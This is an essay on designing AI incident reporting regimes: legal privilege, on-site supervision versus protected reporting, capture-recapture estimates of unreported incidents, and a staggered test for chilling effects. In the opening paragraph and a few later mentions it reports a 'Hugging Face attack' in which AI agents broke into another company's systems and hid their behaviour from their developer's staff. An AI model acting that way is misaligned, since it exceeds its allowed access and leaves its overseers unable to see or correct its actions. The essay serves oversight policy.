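Machine records also have gaps, partly because the company decides what to log and how long to keep it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the memory systems of AI agents may not let investigators trace what happened, and that large numbers of automatic alerts put a heavy burden on the people who check them. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents also took steps that hid their behaviour from OpenAI's staff, a problem that bank examiners do not have with loans.

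People notice many incidents that automatic monitoring misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, which partly explains the gap. The study covers cloud service failures, not agents escaping their controls, so the share may differ for the incidents that most worry supervisors.

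### Small teams and cautious lawyers

Removing names would protect few people at AI developers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and an informed reader could work out which team was involved from a report that mentions a model, a date and a type of test. Denmark rejected anonymised publication for a similar reason. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of nine American industries, adds that people can fear identification even in anonymous schemes. Staff would therefore need legal limits on what readers can do with a report.

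Penalties would fall mainly on the company. AI engineers have no professional licence for a regulator to take away, and California and New York require developers, not their employees, to report. Immunity for individual engineers would not protect the company, and managers could respond by telling staff to write less.

Evidence of this comes from companies that suffer cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that lawyers dominate the response to attacks partly because they are thought able to keep the findings confidential. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers told the researchers that they explicitly tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities. The Stack adds that investigators are often told to leave out phrases such as "these are the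 best practices in information security", presumably because these imply that the company fell short.

These findings come from interviews, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is. The lawyers worried more about lawsuits, in which the other side can demand documents, than about regulators. A regulator's promise not to punish a company would therefore do little to change their advice unless the law also kept the documents out of court. AI companies are getting similar advice. An article in National Law Review recommends that they carry out a legally privileged risk assessment before an agency or congressional committee starts asking questions.

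### Five ways to give outsiders access

The table compares five designs, which a government could also combine.

| Design | Case for it | Nearest precedent | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor on site may read everything | Finds incidents that nobody reported | Bank inspections in Italy | Staff and lawyers may stop writing things down |
| Reports go to a body that cannot punish | Removes the threat from the recipient | NASA's scheme for pilots | Companies may not join, and the regulator may learn little |
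| The regulator reads reports but may not use them against the reporter | Keeps the regulator informed | Denmark's 2001 aviation law | Protecting companies could let them escape responsibility |
| Prompt reports earn milder treatment, and concealment brings a penalty | Makes honesty the cheaper choice | Dutch prosecutors' treatment of private pilots | Has little effect if concealment is hard to discover |
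| Independent investigators examine serious incidents | Establishes causes without relying on the company | The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Investigators need somebody to notice the incident first |

On-site supervision is more practical for AI than for banking because there are so few developers. A supervisor could keep a permanent team at each one, which would also give the companies less chance to prepare for a visit. However, this design is the most likely to drive frank discussion into unrecorded conversations, because staff would know that officials could open any document. The inspectors would also have to examine many kinds of work. Inspections in Portugal changed banks' lending only in the industries they covered, so officials who read only safety-test logs might not affect what staff record about training.

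A recipient that cannot punish anyone may still fail to attract reports. According to Wei and Heim, NASA's aviation scheme has received more than two million reports, but a similar scheme it ran for American railways did poorly. Only 23 of 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. The 23 may have included large companies, so the scheme could have covered far more than 3% of railway staff. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join, because these companies compete strongly and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help to run the FAA's committees with the airlines, but AI companies have almost no unions.

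The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub for AI, probably at NIST. The hub would offer confidentiality and let only government agencies see sensitive details of AI systems. These protections would not reassure a developer whose main fear is another government agency, unless the law also stopped NIST from passing reports to other agencies.

A legal bar on using reports is easier to defend in AI than in aviation. If a pilot's report is the only evidence of a mistake, barring its use means nobody can punish the mistake. An AI agent's actions can also be recorded in a machine log, so the law could protect what employees write about the causes of an incident and still let regulators and courts use the log. American law already draws a similar line between hospitals' safety reports and their patients' medical records. Such a rule for AI would give companies a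 reason to log less, so the law would also need to specify which records they must keep.

Developers already accept limits on how they may use the information they share with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. In an issue brief of May 2026, the Forum calls the first year's results promising but gives no counts, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the implementation details unclear. The agreement is weak evidence about whether developers would report their own failures, because a company can warn others about a new jailbreak without admitting fault.

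Milder treatment for prompt reports can encourage reporting even if the regulator keeps some power to punish. In the first example for the earlier decision rule, a 30% chance of punishment deterred reporting because the expected punishment of 6 exceeded the 3.5 in favor of reporting. Halving the punishment for prompt reports would cut the 6 to 3, which is below 3.5, so a company in that position would report.

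Penalties for concealment also need a clear definition of what to report. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of American data breach laws, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there failed to report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. Complaints measure harm to consumers, not candour, but the loophole shows how a company can stay silent without breaking the law.

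Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) would model their proposed federal agency on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams, it would be able to compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts. Investigations would start only after clear triggers and stay limited to the incident, and the law could protect some confidential information. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, which is a precedent for including events that harmed nobody.

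The United States has tried a similar approach to cyberattacks, with disappointing results. Schneier on Security's *Let's Start Treating Cybersecurity Like It Matters* (2024) criticizes the review board that the government set up in response to SolarWinds, a Russian cyberattack, for never investigating that attack, and calls the recommendations in the board's first three reports simplistic.

An investigation body also can't fully protect the people it questions. Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to give the FBI investigative priority if the attorney general determines that an accident may have been an intentional criminal act. Breaking into another company's computers is often a crime when a person does it deliberately, but if an AI agent did it, it is unclear whose intent would count. Unless Congress settled this, developers might expect anything they told investigators to reach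 the FBI.

Wei and Heim found that few schemes pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite choices. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. Protecting employees' explanations but not machine records would separate learning from accountability in this way. It is harder to decide how far that protection should extend to the company.

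### Where the published proposals disagree

GovAI recommends that compulsory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Including testing is important because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. By contrast, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) sets out a mandatory scheme that covers incidents after deployment and would probably have missed that attack. GovAI also wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve, make agents easier to trace to their developers, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

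The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, disagrees, and thinks voluntary channels are generally better for reporting near misses. It argues that a broad legal duty could bury important reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or harm to their competitive position.

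The worry that important reports will be buried is reasonable, given the theory of crying wolf and the many unsuitable reports that Dutch hospitals filed in 2016. But Denmark's aviation law shows that reports can be compulsory without exposing anyone to punishment for the event itself. A narrow duty would also mean less work and embarrassment for the Forum's members, so their position warrants some caution. Wei and Heim found that near-miss schemes in other industries are usually voluntary, and that researchers agree the schemes should not punish people who report themselves.

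The proposals also differ on legal protection for companies. GovAI wants governments to try safe harbours, which would limit a developer's legal risk in return for early and candid reports. In comments published by LawAI (2025), Gabriel Weil and Arnold call safe harbours that limit ordinary liability for harm "a risky bet" as long as the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has identified robust safeguards.

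A narrow safe harbour could partly satisfy both sides. It might stop a regulator from fining a company over an incident the company reported promptly, while still letting anyone harmed sue. That would do little to change the advice of lawyers who mainly fear lawsuits. Keeping the written report out of court, but not the machine log or other evidence, would address that fear more directly and still allow victims to prove their case. However, victims would lose access to the company's own explanation of what went wrong, which could be their most useful evidence.

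Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI urged Congress to adopt national safety requirements, including rules on reporting incidents. A Senate subcommittee was then examining OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, and the chairman, Josh Hawley, complained that the company had "redacted many important details". A company that supports a reporting law may therefore still not report frankly. In a statement published by LawAI, Arnold said that voluntary reports had proven insufficient and that the government also needed to know more about how companies use their models internally.

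### Measuring under-reporting from the start

A supervisor could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing two lists. Suppose that staff at a developer report 60 incidents in a year. Independent auditors search the machine records without seeing the staff reports and find 40 incidents, of which 12 are also on the staff's list. Staff therefore reported 12 of the auditors' 40, or 30%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 60 reports are 30% of the total, which gives

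60 × 40 / 12 = 200 incidents

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 appear on neither. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that auditors are equally likely to find an incident whether or not staff reported it. This assumption often fails because some incidents are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose that 50 of the 200 incidents are conspicuous. Staff report 40 of them and the auditors find 30, so about 24 appear on both lists. Of the other 150, staff report 20 and the auditors find 10, with about one on both lists. The totals are still 60 and 40, but the overlap is now 25.

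The opposite error occurs if staff don't bother to report incidents they know the monitoring software has already detected. The table shows both errors when the true number of incidents is 200.

| Relationship between the lists | Incidents on both | Estimated total | Estimated reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 200 | 30% |
| Both tend to contain conspicuous incidents | 25 | 96 | 63% |
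| Staff leave out what the software caught | 6 | 400 | 15% |

Estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately reduces the first error, but the counts soon become very small. In the example, one quiet incident appears on both lists, which gives an estimate of 200 quiet incidents (20 × 10 / 1). A second would halve the estimate to 100. A third list would help to show whether the other two are independent. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a mix of reporting channels, and reports from victims and outside researchers could provide that third list.

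Even if the lists are independent, chance makes the estimate imprecise. With 12 matches out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from roughly 16% to 44%. False alarms also distort the result. In the study of cloud services, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors detected were false alarms. If four of the auditors' 40 incidents were false alarms, the reporting rate would be 12 out of 36, or 33%, and the estimated total would fall to 180.

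Both lists must also count incidents in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count once or many times. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. Staff might describe it in one report, but an auditor might record it as hundreds of events. The supervisor would need to set a rule before either side started counting.

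This kind of comparison cannot count incidents that leave no machine record, such as an engineer noticing a dangerous setting just before starting a test. It works best for events that leave a clear trace. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Such collisions can leave physical evidence and seldom embarrass the pilot, so 91% is probably close to the best reporting rate a supervisor of AI developers could hope for.

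### A staggered test for a chill

To find out whether access itself discourages reporting, a supervisor could gain access to different teams' reports at different times. Suppose the developers have 24 comparable teams between them. For the first six months, the only outsiders who read the teams' reports are auditors, who measure each team's reporting rate and may not pass on individual cases. The supervisor then gains access to the reports of six teams chosen at random, and to those of six more every six months. All 24 teams have the same legal protection and reporting forms from the start, so only access changes.

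The test compares teams whose reports the supervisor can read with teams whose reports it cannot yet read. If the reporting rate falls from 30% to 24% in the first group and rises from 30% to 32% in the second, the estimated effect of access is a fall of eight percentage points. The auditors should also compare how quickly and how frankly staff report, because the reporting rate alone would not show whether reports had become vaguer.

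At first, the supervisor would have to read the reports without checking them against the machine logs. Checking would make concealment riskier and could increase reporting, which might mask any discouraging effect of the supervisor's access. A later stage could add checks for half of the teams and measure their effect separately.

Teams in the same company also influence each other. If the company's lawyers respond to the first stage by telling every employee to write less, reporting may fall equally in teams whose logs the supervisor can read and in teams whose logs it can't, and the comparison will show no effect. Staff might also become cautious as soon as they hear about the plan, so the auditors should start measuring before the supervisor announces it.

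Introducing access company by company would capture the lawyers' reaction, but there are too few companies for a precise result. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to choose the three that go first. Even if access had no effect, those three would have a one in 20 chance of showing the three largest falls in reporting.

Small effects would be hard to detect among teams too. If incidents are independent, the auditors would need to find about 120 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the reporting rate from 30% to 15%. To detect a fall from 30% to 27%, the loss of one report in ten, they would need about 3,500 in each group. Serious incidents are too rare for that, but machine records might contain enough minor ones.
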